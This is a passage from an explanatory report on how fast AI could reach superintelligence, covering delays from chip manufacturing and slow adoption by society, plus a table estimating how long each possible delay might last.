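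Hardware improves much more slowly than software, because designing a chip, building a factory and installing the machines takes years. A takeoff that needed ten two-year chip generations would take 20 years. AI could speed up the design work, and robots might eventually speed up construction, but those robots would have to be built first. *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work* (Kording and Marinescu, 2025) makes a similar distinction for the whole economy, between AI, which grows at the speed of computing, and physical equipment and labour, which don't.

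This delay matters only if software improvements run out before AI becomes superintelligent on existing chips. The evidence would be that successive new algorithms improved AI only slightly on current chips, while each new generation of chips brought a clear jump.

### Slow use by society

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that AI will transform society over decades, as electricity did. They distinguished between advances in AI methods, the development of useful products, and the adoption of those products by people and organisations. Factory owners needed about 40 years to get the full benefit of electric motors, because they had to redesign their buildings and the way people worked. Hospitals and other places where mistakes are dangerous have even more reason to move slowly.

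So far, the economic evidence fits this view. In a 2026 survey of over 5,000 executives, nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment in the past three years. On average, they expected it to raise productivity by only 1.4% over the next three. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) notes that Charles Jones expects only modest economic effects in the medium term, although he accepts that AI's abilities will keep growing very fast. Software makes up about 2% of US output, so if weak links limit growth, even an infinite amount of software would make the country only about 2% richer.

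Slow adoption doesn't directly delay superintelligence. An AI company can use a new model in its own research the day the model is ready, without waiting for hospitals to redesign their work. Slow adoption would probably widen the gap between what AI can do in tests and what most businesses do with it.

But Narayanan and Kapoor also argued that slow adoption could slow the improvement of AI's abilities, because developers often have to learn from real use, and safety limits how fast they can do so. The makers of self-driving cars, for example, spent years collecting experience on public roads. Slow adoption would also mean less revenue, and investors might stop paying for new data centres before the takeoff was complete. Both effects are stronger for skills such as nursing or negotiation than for AI research, where developers use their own systems.

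### Which delays could last decades

The table gives a judgement of how long each cause could delay superintelligence, starting from today's early seed AIs.

| Cause | Likely delay if it binds | What would make it longer or shorter |
|---|---|---|
| Weak start | Years | Decades for a seed as weak as Eurisko |
| Harder ideas | Decades | Only years if returns to research are close to 1 or above |
| Compute for experiments | Years | Decades if growth in chip production slows sharply |
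| Data and real-world feedback | Years for AI research | Decades for fields that depend on long physical trials |
| Tasks left to people | Years | Decades if people keep a large share of the work |
| Limits on parallel work | Years | Longer if coordination tools stop improving |
| Training runs | Months per model, years in total | Longer if each model brings only a small gain |
| Chip factories | Years per generation, decades in total | No delay if existing chips are enough |
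| Slow use by society | Little direct delay | Longer if AI companies run short of money or data |

These delays add up when one step can't begin until another ends, as when a new model needs chips from a factory that nobody has built. But some steps can overlap. If human reviewers finish their work during a three-month experiment, the review adds no time.

A takeoff lasting decades is most plausible if two of these causes occur together. Returns to research would have to be well below 1, so that extra AI researchers soon stopped making much difference, and the supply of chips would have to grow much more slowly than it does now. With only one of these causes, superintelligence might still arrive within several years, because rapid growth in compute can offset low returns to research, and rapid software progress can offset a shortage of chips.
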